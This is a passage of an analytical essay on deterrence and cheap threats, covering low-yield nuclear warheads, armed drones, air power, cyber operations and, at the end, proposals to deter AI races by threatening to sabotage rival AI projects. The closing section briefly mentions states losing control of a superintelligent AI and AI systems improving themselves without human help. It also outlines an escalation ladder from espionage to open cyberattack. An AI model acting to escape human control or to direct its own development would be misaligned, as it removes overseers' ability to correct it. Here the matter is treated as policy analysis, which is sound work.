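The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press accept that nuclear weapons meant stalemate and slaughter in the later decades of the Cold War, but they think more accurate weapons have changed this. In 2009 they proposed a new generation of accurate low-yield weapons to deter nuclear-armed states that the United States might have to fight with conventional forces. A government losing such a war might use a nuclear weapon to make the Americans stop. It might doubt that the United States would destroy its cities in reply, but it could more easily believe that the United States would attack its remaining nuclear weapons if this killed few civilians. Lodal's reply, *The Counterforce Fantasy*, agreed that a president needs credible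 options besides destroying cities, but not that this was the right one. A general difficulty with such attacks is that an enemy may fire its nuclear weapons early if it expects to lose them.

The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review called for a low-yield warhead for submarine-launched missiles, the W76-2. The navy had deployed it by early 2020. Its yield is secret, but outside experts usually put it at about 5 kilotons, a third of the Hiroshima bomb's. *Strengthening Deterrence and Reducing Nuclear Risks*, published by New Paradigms Forum, sets out the reasoning, which is that Russia or China would be more willing to start a war if it thought the United States had no proportionate reply to a small nuclear attack and might give in. In *Not Imaginary*, Amato (2026) still defends the warhead, arguing that this gap in deterrence is real.

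Critics answer that small weapons lower the threshold for nuclear war, because a president who would never order a large attack might order a small one. Former Secretary of State George Shultz told the Senate in 2018 that "a nuclear weapon is a nuclear weapon", and that whoever used a small one would go on to a bigger one. Another worry is that the W76-2 flies on the same missile as much more powerful warheads, so an enemy watching it approach couldn't tell which kind was coming.

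The cost of a nuclear strike to the state that launches it depends on the risk of escalation as well as on yield. Suppose that all-out nuclear war would cost the United States 4,000 units and that a small strike would cost it 20, apart from any escalation. If the strike has a 10% chance of leading to all-out war, its expected execution cost is 20 + 400, or 420. If the chance is only 0.5%, the cost is 40. So the small strike is cheap only if escalation is very unlikely, and nobody knows whether it is, because no state has used a nuclear weapon against another nuclear power. An article summarised in Military Strategy Magazine (2025) argues that limited nuclear use could now, under certain conditions, achieve political aims without a full-scale nuclear war. Paul Nitze's 1961 objection that three weapons would lead to six and then to twelve remains just as plausible.

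Both camps can be right about part of the problem, as another hypothetical example shows. Suppose small weapons make an American nuclear response so much more believable that they halve the chance of an enemy attack.

| American options | Chance of an attack | Chance of a nuclear response to it | Chance that the response leads to all-out war | Overall chance of all-out war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
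| Large weapons only | 20% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Small weapons, escalation fairly likely | 10% | 30% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Small weapons, escalation unlikely | 10% | 30% | 2% | 0.06% |

In the second row, low-yield weapons prevent half the attacks but triple the danger of all-out war. In the third, they reduce both the attacks and the danger of all-out war. Low-yield weapons probably make a nuclear response more believable, but a government that buys them to make deterrence safer is betting that the value in the fourth column will be favorable.

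### Armed drones

Drones are a clearer example of a cheap threat, because using one doesn't raise the prospect of nuclear war. In *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, the political scientist Amy Zegart (2014) divided the cost of a military threat into lives, money and political will, and argued that drones were cheap in all three. Their crews sit in another country. A Reaper drone cost about $12 million and an F-22 fighter ten times as much, while keeping one American service member in Afghanistan cost about $2.1 million a year. Polls showed that Americans strongly favoured drone strikes on terrorists.

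Theorists had long held that actions that require sacrifice make the most convincing threats. Zegart thought drones might reverse this, because sending troops shows that a government is willing to start a fight but not that it will keep fighting once its soldiers start dying. A government with drones can plausibly tell an enemy that it will attack "all day long, with no risk to me".

In *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2018), Zegart argues that drones are easy to sustain in a long war and make punishment more certain, because they can watch a target for hours and then hit it precisely. She borrowed the point about certainty from criminology, where certainty of punishment tends to matter more than severity. Cameras at traffic lights, for example, have reduced offences more than extra police patrols and higher fines. Drones also change the relative losses in war, since the user loses very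 little and the target may lose a great deal.

To test these ideas, Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers between 2015 and 2017. Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* describes them as experienced officers taking classes at the National Defense University and the Naval War College in the United States. Zegart asked them what makes a threat believable and how far drones would spread, with some answers given on a seven-point scale of importance. She found that costly signals were less credible than theorists had assumed and that drones could show resolve in new ways. Four in five officers expected 50 countries or fewer to have armed drones within ten years.

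Officers are a better guide to how governments think than the students who fill in most surveys, but Zegart acknowledged that a questionnaire can't reproduce the stakes of a real conflict. The officers were also judging threats in the abstract, not deciding whether to give something up. (Zegart was at the time a director of Kratos, a company that develops combat drones.)

Zegart's claim also applied only to the next generation of drones, and only to states that have them confronting states that don't. An article in War on the Rocks objected that the drones then in service couldn't survive enemy air defences, so they would usually be unable to carry out the threat. And it may not last that only one side has such drones. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems’ Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* predicts that several parties to a conflict will often have long-endurance drones, unlike the one-sided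 use Americans have been used to since 2001. If both sides can punish cheaply, neither has the advantage Zegart described.

Drones may still make crises less dangerous. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran war games in which national security professionals responded to the loss of an American aircraft. The scenarios were identical except that some groups lost a drone and others a crewed plane. The games and a survey experiment with military officers supported the idea that people retaliate less for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed plane.

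Lin-Greenberg accepts that drones make it easier to use force in the first place, so they may lead to more incidents but fewer serious ones. But an opponent that can shoot down drones without provoking much anger can resist the threatener with little risk, which makes a drone patrol a poor tripwire.

### Actions that any government could afford

The case against cheap threats begins with the difficulty of telling a determined government from a half-hearted one, since both will say they are determined. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) described two ways a leader can show determination more convincingly than by words alone. One is to sink costs by spending something now that can't be recovered, such as the money it takes to mobilise troops. The other is to tie one's hands by creating a penalty for backing down, such as the anger of voters who heard the promise.

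Suppose a determined government values a disputed island at 20 and a half-hearted one values it at 5. Either could send a fleet at a cost of 8. If the rival would then give way, the determined government would come out 12 ahead and the half-hearted one 3 behind. Only the determined one would send the fleet, so the rival can treat it as a sign of determination. Now suppose either government could send drones instead, at a cost of 2. Both would come out ahead if the rival gave way, so both would send them, and the rival would have no reason to think that a government sending drones is determined.

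In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by sinking costs or by tying their hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, found that bluffing becomes possible once the model includes the main purpose of mobilisation, which is to win wars. Mobilising sinks costs because the government pays for it whatever happens, and it also ties hands because better odds of victory make fighting more attractive than backing down.

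Mobilising can commit a government to fight when it would otherwise give in. For example, a government might gain 20 by winning a war and lose 12 by fighting it, with a chance of winning equal to its share of the forces on both sides. With equal forces, it expects 10 − 12, or −2, so it would rather give in. If it triples its own forces, its chance of winning rises to 75% and it expects 15 − 12, or 3, so it would now fight. The money it spent on mobilising doesn't affect this decision because it can't be recovered.

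On this account, the cost of a military move matters less than its effect on the likely result of a war. A cheap weapon that greatly improved a state's chances of winning would make its threats more believable. But Slantchev doubts that such weapons are common. In *Military Threats*, he warns that governments can't have military coercion "on the cheap", because a token force doesn't change how a war would go. He thinks a powerful state may even have to mobilise far more than the issue seems to justify.

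### The American record

In 2011 the United States and its allies threatened Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, with air strikes unless his forces stopped advancing on the rebel-held city of Benghazi. He had good reason to believe them, since American aircraft had bombed his country in 1986, but he kept fighting through months of strikes. Pfundstein Chamberlain's *Cheap Threats* offers an explanation for cases like this. It covers compellent threats, which are meant to make a target change what it is already doing, and draws on American crises from 1945 to 2007.

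Pfundstein argues in *Credibility is Not Enough*, the dissertation behind the book, that threats became cheap for the United States to issue and to carry out after the Cold War, because it had no rival superpower to fear and relied increasingly on air power, volunteers, contractors, allies and borrowed money. In the dissertation's formal model, when threats are cheap, a superpower with a strong motive and one with a weak motive may behave identically early in a crisis, both making threats and starting to bomb. The target believes the threat but can't tell whether the superpower will go on to defeat it, so it may choose to endure the bombing.

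The figures seem to support this. Pfundstein Chamberlain (2016), in *It is Time to Drive a Stake into the Heart*, reports that the United States carried out every explicit compellent threat that a target defied. Yet targets gave in to 55% of the threats during the Cold War and only 25% afterwards. If targets complied whenever they believed a threat, a country with that record should have succeeded more often.

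The political scientist Todd Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, points out that these percentages come from just 19 cases, 11 in the Cold War and 8 after it. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. Sechser also disputes three of the six Cold War successes:

- In 1953 Dulles supposedly threatened China with nuclear weapons to end the Korean War. There is no evidence that the message reached China, which in any case made no concession it hadn't already agreed to.
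- In 1970 the United States sent ships to the Mediterranean while Syrian tanks were invading Jordan. The aim was to keep the Soviet Union out, and what stopped the tanks was mechanical breakdown and Jordanian resistance.
- In 1972 American bombers attacked Hanoi and Haiphong, and North Vietnam then signed a peace agreement. It had accepted almost the same terms three months earlier.

Without these cases, the Cold War success rate falls to 27%, about the same as the later rate. Sechser admits that all three are ambiguous, but a pattern that depends on ambiguous cases is weak evidence.

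Even a real decline in the success rate could have another cause. Eight threats in 17 years is about twice the Cold War frequency. If threats became cheap to carry out, Washington may have started making them in disputes where it had little hope of success. For example, if ten threats in promising disputes succeed six times, and ten more in unpromising disputes succeed once, the overall success rate falls from 60% to 35%, even though threats in promising disputes still succeed 60% of the time.

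Pfundstein Chamberlain's case studies are more informative than the percentages. As the theory predicts, the Soviet Union gave in over Cuba in 1962, when the threat was extremely dangerous for the United States to make, and Libya resisted in 2011. Iraq fits the theory less well, because Saddam Hussein resisted both the threat of 1991 and the costlier one of 2003. Captured records and his interrogations indicate that in 2003 he believed the United States would attack but, having survived its earlier attempts to coerce him, wrongly doubted that it would do what was needed to overthrow him.

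Sechser reads this evidence differently. If force were really cheap for the United States, Saddam and Qaddafi would have had no reason to doubt that it would keep fighting. They doubted it because a long ground war was still very expensive, so force was "not cheap enough". In 2011 President Obama publicly ruled out sending ground troops to Libya, so Qaddafi didn't have to guess how determined the Americans were. This seems the better explanation of Libya, although it fits Pfundstein Chamberlain's view that the bombing itself did little to frighten him.

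### Air power in crises

In *Flying to Fail*, the political scientist Abigail Post (2019) used a much larger set of cases. She compared air, naval and land demonstrations in 210 attempts at compellence, and found that threats backed by aircraft were less likely to succeed than those backed by ships or troops. She argues that sending aircraft suggests a lack of resolve because it costs less money, puts fewer lives at risk, commits a leader less politically, doesn't raise the risk of a clash, and does little to change the balance of power.

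The last reason is that troops on a border can take territory, whereas aircraft on a runway can't. A target might therefore give way to troops simply because it would lose to them, regardless of the determination they signal. Post and Sechser, in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, later tried to separate the military explanation from the one based on determination. They found that mobilising forces in a crisis makes compellent threats more effective, but probably because it changes the local balance of military power rather than because of its political effects. That counts against the idea that targets respond mainly to expense, and in favour of Slantchev's view that moves matter when they affect the fighting.

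The finding about aircraft also depends on the data. An earlier thesis, *Strength in Signals* (Post 2014), found that land, naval and air demonstrations worked equally well and that spending more on them made no difference. The later study is the better guide, but the change in results is a reason not to rely on it too heavily. Governments may also send aircraft when they care less about a dispute, in which case air threats would fail more often even if targets ignored the kind of force they faced.

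### Do the two sides really disagree?

Separating the harm done by the cheap action from the harm that might follow it resolves much of the dispute. Suppose the target would gain 10 units by defying a threat and is 95% sure the threatener will respond with an air strike. If the strike would do 12 units of harm, the expected harm is 11.4, so the target complies without needing to know whether the threatener would go further.

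If the strike would do only 4 units of harm, the expected harm is 3.8, and the other 6.2 needed to make the target comply has to come from fear of something worse. An invasion might do 40, in which case the target would comply only if it saw more than a 15.5% chance of one. The air strike doesn't raise that estimate, because a government that would never invade would be just as willing to launch it as one that would. So Zegart can be right that the threat of a strike is credible even if Pfundstein Chamberlain is right that the target will defy it.

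They do disagree about whether the harm adds up over repeated attacks in which the attacker loses little. Three strikes that do 4 units of harm each would together outweigh the gain of 10, and a government that loses nothing by striking can keep going. This is Zegart's best reply. It works if the damage accumulates faster than the target can repair it, hide from it or get used to it. Qaddafi held out under air attack for months, but he was fighting to stay in power, and probably no amount of bombing that left him in power would have outweighed that.

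A cheap threat is therefore most useful for protecting small things. It could also serve as the first step in a series if the target already believes that the threatener would take the later steps, but much of the deterrence would then come from those later, costlier steps.

### Stopping an act and reversing one

Most of the evidence against cheap threats comes from attempts to compel, which is harder than deterring. A government that gives in to a deterrent threat carries on as before and can say it never meant to attack, whereas one that gives in to a compellent threat has to publicly withdraw an army or hand over a weapon, and may worry that the next demand will be larger. Columbia CWP's *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025), which summarises a chapter by the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss, puts the historical success rate of compellence at only 35%. In the terms of the running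 example, the target of a compellent threat usually has more to lose by complying, so the threatened harm has to be greater.

Pfundstein Chamberlain draws the same distinction and left deterrent threats out of her data, so we can't infer from her results how often a cheap threat would have stopped Iraq or Libya from acting in the first place. Zegart's definition of coercion covers both kinds of threat, so her survey doesn't settle this either.

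A similar count of deterrent threats would be hard to interpret. When a deterrent threat works completely, there is no crisis to record. Fearon (2002) argues in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that researchers have disagreed about how often deterrence succeeds partly because states choose which disputes to enter. A state that challenges a well-known threat has usually taken it into account already, so the recorded cases include too many targets who were never likely to be deterred.

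Syria is a rare case in which a cheap deterrent threat was tested more than once. In 2012 Obama warned the Syrian government not to use chemical weapons. It killed hundreds of people with the nerve agent sarin in August 2013, and Obama prepared limited missile strikes that would have put few Americans at risk. He then asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give, and dropped the plan when Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons. The missiles were affordable, but using them was politically difficult.

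Within days of another sarin attack in April 2017, President Trump had 59 cruise missiles fired at a Syrian air base. A year later Syrian forces attacked the town of Douma with chlorine, and the United States struck again, this time with Britain and France. By the time of the Douma attack, the Syrian government could hardly have doubted that the Americans would respond. The first strike may have led it to switch from sarin to chlorine, but it was evidently willing to lose some aircraft and buildings to win a battle near its own capital.

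## How a threat can be too cheap to deter

In most of the examples so far, a target escapes punishment if it complies. That is a fair assumption when punishing is expensive, because a government that already has what it wants has no reason to bear the expense. It is much less safe when punishing is cheap. A government that could wreck a rival's factory at almost no cost to itself might do so even if the rival complies, because it prefers its rivals weak.

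In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2018) argues that a threat's deterrent value depends on the probability that the threatener will carry it out after a provocation, minus the probability that it will carry it out without one. If the two are equal, the threat does not deter, however frightening it is. Schelling's example in *The Art of Commitment* is "One more step and I shoot", which deters only if the listener also believes that he won't be shot if he stops.

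In the running example, the target gains G = 10 by violating and suffers H = 40 if the threatener punishes it. Let p be the chance of punishment after a violation, as before, and let q be the chance of punishment after compliance. A target that violates ends up with G − pH on average, and one that complies ends up with −qH. Complying is therefore better when

(p − q) × H > G.

Suppose the target expects punishment with a probability of 0.95 if it violates and 0.80 if it complies. The difference of 0.15, multiplied by 40, is only 6, so the threat fails even though it is almost certain to be carried out. A much less credible threat, with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.02, succeeds because 0.38 × 40 is 15.2. These numbers are made up.

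With the first pair of numbers, the target averages −28 if it violates and −32 if it complies. It expects to suffer badly either way, so it might as well violate and take the 10. Schelling saw the same problem in discussions of surprise attack. An enemy who believes that an attack is coming regardless has more reason to do what the threat was meant to prevent, and to do it sooner.

Governments sometimes hope to deter by keeping their enemies guessing. Myerson accepts that the time and place of a punitive strike should come as a surprise, but thinks the enemy should know as exactly as possible what will provoke one and how large it will be. A leader who seems not to mind the costs of war may be more frightening, because that raises p. A leader whom nobody can predict raises q as well, and alarms allies who don't want to be dragged into a war. (Schelling's threats that leave something to chance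 also have a q above zero, since the disaster may happen before the target can obey.)

### The range of costs that works

What the threatener gains by punishing may depend on what the target has done. Suppose that punishing a violation would bring the threatener 12, because it would recover some of what the target took. Punishing a target that had complied would bring only 4, from having a weaker rival. The threatener punishes whenever this benefit is larger than the execution cost, c. It will therefore punish a violation if c is below 12, and will punish a compliant target if c is below 4. The threat and the promise are both believable only if

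benefit after compliance < execution cost < benefit after violation.

If c is 15, the threat is a bluff. If c is 8, the threatener will punish only violations, which is what it wants the target to believe. If c is 2, it will punish the target whether or not the target complies.

The target usually has to guess c. In that case p is the chance that c is below 12, q is the chance that it is below 4, and p − q is the chance that it is between 4 and 12. The table assumes the target considers every value of c from zero up to some maximum equally likely, and shows what happens as that maximum falls.

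| Possible values of c | Chance of punishment after violation (p) | Chance of punishment after compliance (q) | (p − q) × H | What the target does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 24% | 8% | 6.4 | Violates |
| 0 to 20 | 60% | 20% | 16 | Complies |
| 0 to 10 | 100% | 40% | 24 | Complies |
| 0 to 5 | 100% | 80% | 8 | Violates |

The argument for cheaper threats holds for the first three rows. In the fourth, the target is certain that the threatener will punish a violation but commits one anyway.

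Myerson describes the same balance, in which others won't believe a state's threats if it is too averse to fighting, or its promises if it isn't averse enough. He expects weak states to have more trouble with threats and powerful ones with promises, because a powerful state is more confident that it can limit the damage to itself. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* likewise ties the credibility of a state's assurances to its power and its reputation for restraint.

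A reputation for keeping one's word widens the range. If the threatener would lose 3 by breaking either its threat or its promise, it will carry out the threat at any cost up to 15 and keep the promise at any cost above 1, so the threat with an execution cost of 2 now works. But this helps only if somebody notices the broken promise. Myerson thinks neutral governments are usually the best public judges of a state's reliability, since its rivals have little reason to be honest about it. A state that can commit sabotage in secret has less to lose by breaking its word, because neutral governments can't condemn an attack they never hear about. Voters may not help either, because in Myerson's view they tend to value toughness over restraint.

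A deterrent threat comes with a promise not to carry it out if the rival complies, and sometimes no execution cost makes both believable. Sabotaging a rival's arms factory or AI project, for example, may be worth 12 to the threatener whether or not the rival has broken any rule. Any cost low enough to make the threat believable then also makes the promise unbelievable, unless reputation or something else gives the threatener a reason to keep it.

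### Targets that expect to suffer either way

Strengthening a threat can weaken a government's promise not to punish a target that gives in. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) calls the difficulty of making both the threat and the promise believable the "assurance dilemma". For example, moving an army to the border makes an invasion more believable whether the target refuses or agrees.

The book's introduction, *When Do Threats Work?*, explains why researchers paid little attention to the promise not to punish a target that complies. They assumed the promise was credible without further assurance, because punishing is costly and no sensible government would do it after getting what it wanted. On that reasoning, the cost of punishment protects a compliant target, and a cheap punishment removes that protection.

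Pauly emphasises other reasons why targets fear punishment after complying. A government may use one punishment to enforce several demands, so meeting one of them doesn't spare the target. A second government, or a hostile legislature, may punish the target even if the first government is satisfied. Complying may also require the target to confess to something the threatener didn't know about, which could provoke new demands.

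He studied four countries under pressure to give up nuclear weapons programmes:

- **South Africa** refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s. Its leaders thought that economic sanctions would continue because of apartheid, whatever they did about the bomb.
- **Iraq** destroyed its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but never fully disclosed them. Saddam Hussein came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. He told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".
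- **Libya** gave up its programme in 2003. American and British officials had shown Qaddafi how much they already knew about it, so he could admit to it without telling them much that was new.
- **Iran** accepted limits on its programme in 2015, after the Obama administration had separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy. Israel had also decided, for the time being, against air strikes.

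Two of these targets had good reason to worry. American and British aircraft helped overthrow Qaddafi in 2011, and the Trump administration reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018.

The documents and recordings from Iraq are especially good evidence because they show what a target said in private. But Pauly studied only cases of compellence concerning a single kind of weapon, and he didn't compare cheap punishments with expensive ones. His cases support the claim that q matters, but they don't show that q rises as punishment gets cheaper. That second claim rests mainly on the reasoning above. Iran is also a partial exception. In 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, it scaled back its weapons work although nobody had offered it any assurance. Pauly argues that targets will accept a greater risk of betrayal to avoid a more severe punishment. This agrees with the formula, in which a larger H makes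 up for a smaller difference between p and q.

In the book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly applies the idea to Japan in 1941. Japan got about 80% of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies that summer to stop Japanese expansion. When Japan's negotiators offered concessions in late August and early September, President Roosevelt added conditions, and on 26 November the United States presented ten more demands. On Pauly's reading, Japanese leaders concluded that the embargo would never end and chose a war they knew they would probably lose. He accepts that no theory of coercion can fully explain the decision. The American demands may have been more than Japan would ever have accepted, even if it had been certain of getting oil in return.

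Pauly also considers punishments that the threatener no longer has a reason to carry out once the target complies. In 2016 Turkey's president threatened to put refugees on buses to the European Union unless it paid more towards looking after them. Paying for their housing and food in Turkey would itself make Turkey less likely to send them on. In such cases the threatener needs no special reputation for restraint, and the threat is close to what Schelling called a warning.

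### Cyber operations are already in use

Governments break into each other's computer networks all the time, mostly to spy and steal but occasionally to do damage. This makes cyber operations a hard test for the idea that cheap actions can serve as threats. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett, three American strategists, developed cyber persistence theory to explain why governments use these operations continuously instead of holding them in reserve.

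*Prescribing a New Paradigm for Cyber Competition* (Perkovich, 2022), a review of the book on the theory, explains that the theory starts from the structure of the internet. The network as a whole is hard to crash, but billions of devices on it are vulnerable, and the tools for exploiting them are relatively cheap. Every government is therefore always within reach of its rivals, and one that waits for a provocation before acting will fall behind those that don't.

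The typical operation is a cyber fait accompli, in which the attacker takes something and keeps it because the victim doesn't notice or is unable or unwilling to respond. *The Fait Accompli and Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace* (Fischerkeller, 2020) gives the example of North Korea, which took about $2 billion from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges to pay for its weapons. North Korea wanted the money itself and wasn't trying to change anyone's behaviour by threatening to steal.

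If this account is right, q is close to 1 for these operations. A government gains nothing by threatening to hack a rival that it is already hacking and plans to keep hacking. The United States has partly adopted the same view. In 2018 its Cyber Command took up a doctrine of "persistent engagement", constantly looking for and disrupting hostile activity on foreign networks. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2023), in *Letter to the Editor*, insist that this is an alternative to deterrence, not a way of carrying it out. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* describes an American move from "threatening to act" to acting.

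Persistent engagement may make promises of restraint harder to believe. Perkovich reports that the Russian, Iranian and Chinese officials and experts he has talked to typically assume that the United States has better offensive tools than they do, and that any rules it proposes are meant to preserve its lead. People who think this have little reason to expect good behaviour to bring them relief.

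The main reply is that governments hold back from the most destructive operations. Lindsay's *Restrained by design* (2017) describes cyber conflict as varied but limited in severity, partly because defence and deterrence become more feasible in politically sensitive cases. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* suggests that it may be easier to deter a major state from destroying an electricity grid than from doing something less serious. Fischerkeller and Harknett, two of the theory's founders, agree with much of this. Their *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy* (2021) says that cross-domain deterrence seems to discourage cyber operations as damaging as an armed attack. Cross-domain deterrence means using threats of one type to discourage behaviour of another, such as threatening a military strike in response to a cyberattack (Lindsay and Gartzke,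 *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, 2016).

The range of costs helps reconcile the two positions. Stealing a company's designs brings a benefit at any time and rarely provokes much retaliation, so its execution cost is too low to work as a threat. Blacking out a rival's cities would bring little benefit in peacetime and might start a war. Once a war had begun, it would bring more benefit and add less danger, so a threat to do it in response to an invasion could fall within the range.

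But deterrence may not be the reason destructive operations are rare. In *Policy Roundtable*, a collection by Chesney, Smeets and colleagues, Lindsay argues that important targets are also harder to break into undetected. In the same collection, the political scientist Joshua Rovner notes that foreign governments have apparently prepared for attacks on American infrastructure without carrying them out, and suggests that the risks may explain why. Preparation without attack is better evidence of deterrence than an absence of attacks alone, because it suggests that the attacker has at least some of the means. But the attacker might be saving its access for a war.

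*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) provides more direct evidence from 394 war games with 1,090 players. Each player chose an action, saw any threats from the other players, and could then change the plan before carrying it out. This let the researchers see threats stop planned attacks, which is almost impossible to observe in real disputes. Players were as likely to abandon a cyberattack as a conventional one, but cyber threats were less effective than nuclear threats at changing players' plans. Players also made far fewer threats when they faced a possible cyberattack, as though they regarded it as inevitable.

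These results count against the view that threats can't stop cyber operations. They are weaker evidence against cyber persistence theory's claim that cyber operations make poor threats. It is uncertain how far the results apply to real governments, because players in a war game don't suffer real losses. Restraint in ordinary times also may not carry over to a crisis. Fischerkeller and colleagues point out that no state has used cyber capabilities in a military crisis between nuclear-armed equals. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) likewise treats the effect of these capabilities on stability as dependent on the situation.

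### A secret weapon is hard to threaten with

A threatener that reveals a secret way into a rival's computers may lose it, because the rival can then fix the flaw. An article in War on the Rocks about zero-day exploits, which use software flaws still unknown to the defender, extends the problem to any secret and costly way into a target's system.

Suppose the threatener has secret access to a rival's power stations and could use it to do 40 units of harm. If the threat is vague, the rival might think there is only a 15% chance that the access is real, so the expected harm is 0.15 × 40, or 6. If the threatener gives details, the rival might be 90% sure that the access is real, but would then make repairs that leave the attack only a 10% chance of working. The expected harm would fall to 0.9 × 0.1 × 40, or 3.6. Neither threat would deter the rival from an action that gains it 10 units.

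The threatener may also lose the access while it waits. If using the access today would bring the threatener 20, and there is a 30% chance that routine updates will close the hole within a year, keeping it for a year reduces its expected value to 14. A threatener that promises not to use the access unless the target misbehaves therefore gives up some of this expected value, and may be tempted to use the access while it can. In their own essay in the Chesney and colleagues collection, Fischerkeller and Harknett quote Lindsay's view that deception is more useful for gaining "some positive benefit today" than for threatening harm tomorrow.

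A weapon that is cheap to use may have been expensive to prepare. In a book reviewed in Lawfare, Lindsay disputes the popular belief that hacking is cheap and easy for weaker states, though the reviewer thinks he relies on too few cases. Finding a way into a well-guarded system can take years. Once the money for that work is spent, it no longer affects the decision to attack, but the risk of retaliation and the loss of the access still do.

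States can partly get around the problem. Rovner notes that they sometimes hint at secret abilities to make a rival doubt its defences. A state with several ways into a system could reveal one and keep the others, and a state known for past attacks may not need to reveal anything. Repairs can also be slow. Fischerkeller describes a Windows flaw that became public in April 2017 and attackers had used in four kinds of malicious software by October. But a threatener can't count on a government's most closely guarded systems staying unrepaired for that long, especially after announcing an interest in them.

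Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, is the best-known example of sabotage that a state carried out without threatening it first. It damaged centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran was enriching uranium. Perkovich attributes the operation to the United States and Israel and lists it among cyber faits accomplis. The damage itself gave the attackers what they wanted by setting back the programme. A warning would have helped Iran find and remove the software.

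Even if Stuxnet was a punishment for enriching uranium against the wishes of both governments, it couldn't persuade Iran to change its behaviour while Iran thought its machines were merely breaking down. Discovery may have made later threats of sabotage more believable, but it also gave Iran a reason to improve its defences and perhaps its own ability to attack. Perkovich says states usually respond this way once they learn that someone has exploited them.

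### Testing and use

A threat can lead to violence in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is testing, in which the target probes how much it can get away with. Too little fear of punishment encourages this. The second is use, which here means that the threatener carries out the threatened act without a violation. The threatener has more reason to do this if it gains from the act itself.

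Schelling compared the way states test a threat to the way a child tests his parents' order to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades about without going deeper, and is soon swimming out of sight. No single step seems worth punishing. States do the same by sending an aircraft over a border, calling it a mistake if anyone objects and sending another if nobody does.

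The political scientist Dan Altman, whose research Fischerkeller summarises, found that states are tempted to make small gains when the line they must not cross is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or hard to verify. Probing is also more likely when the target can easily withdraw or deny it, or when the punishment would do little harm. A cheap punishment can help here because the threatener can respond even to small violations. Schelling suggested that a state might also discourage probing by occasionally reacting when it didn't have to, like someone who leaves a few booby traps about. But a target that can't tell what triggered the reaction may think it could be punished even if it does nothing wrong, so q rises along with p.

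A threatener is more likely to carry out the threatened act when doing so benefits it regardless of what the target does, when retaliation is unlikely, and when the opportunity may soon disappear. Secrecy makes this even more likely, because the threatener can break its promise to hold back without damaging its reputation. Myerson adds that a government may be tempted to attack over a minor provocation to show others that it is able and willing to fight. This could strengthen its other threats, but it gives the target less reason to think that behaving reasonably will keep it safe.

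Lowering the cost of punishment can make targets test a threat less often but make the threatener use the punishment more often. In the earlier table, when the highest possible cost falls from 20 to 10, the chance of punishment after a violation rises from 60% to 100%, so the threat deters more strongly. But the chance that the threatener attacks a target that has done nothing wrong also rises, from 20% to 40%.

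## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the United States and China could deter each other from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, predicted that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and that states would hold back because they expected sabotage. The three called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

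A state that alone had superintelligence might develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals would then have to trust it not to use this power against them. The state might also lose control of the AI, which could be disastrous for everyone. A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project whether it expects the project to succeed or to go wrong. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then quickly become too large to close.

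They thought that states were already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax", and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A company could fix some of this, but only with time and money that it would rather spend on staying ahead.

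MAIM is advice as well as a prediction. The proposal calls for governments to tell each other which AI projects they would treat as dangerous, accept inspections, put data centres far from cities, and avoid protecting them so well that sabotage becomes impossible. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the claim that rivals *will* restrain each other in this way from the claim that they *should*. Most published objections are to the prediction.

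### From espionage to missile strikes

The proposal includes an escalation ladder from small, secret attacks to large, open ones. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two reasons for starting with small attacks. The target gets a chance to back down before the attacks get worse, and the attacker learns whether a small attack is enough.

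Nobody has measured what each step would cost or achieve. The entries below are rough judgements about a dispute between the United States and China.

| Step | Execution cost | Potency | Deniability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Very low, since both states already spy | Low, though a stolen model would narrow the target's lead | High |
| Covert sabotage | Low unless the target traces it | Low to moderate, since the target can usually recover | High at first, lower with repetition |
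| Open cyberattack | Moderate, mostly from the risk of retaliation | Moderate, perhaps months of delay | Little or none |
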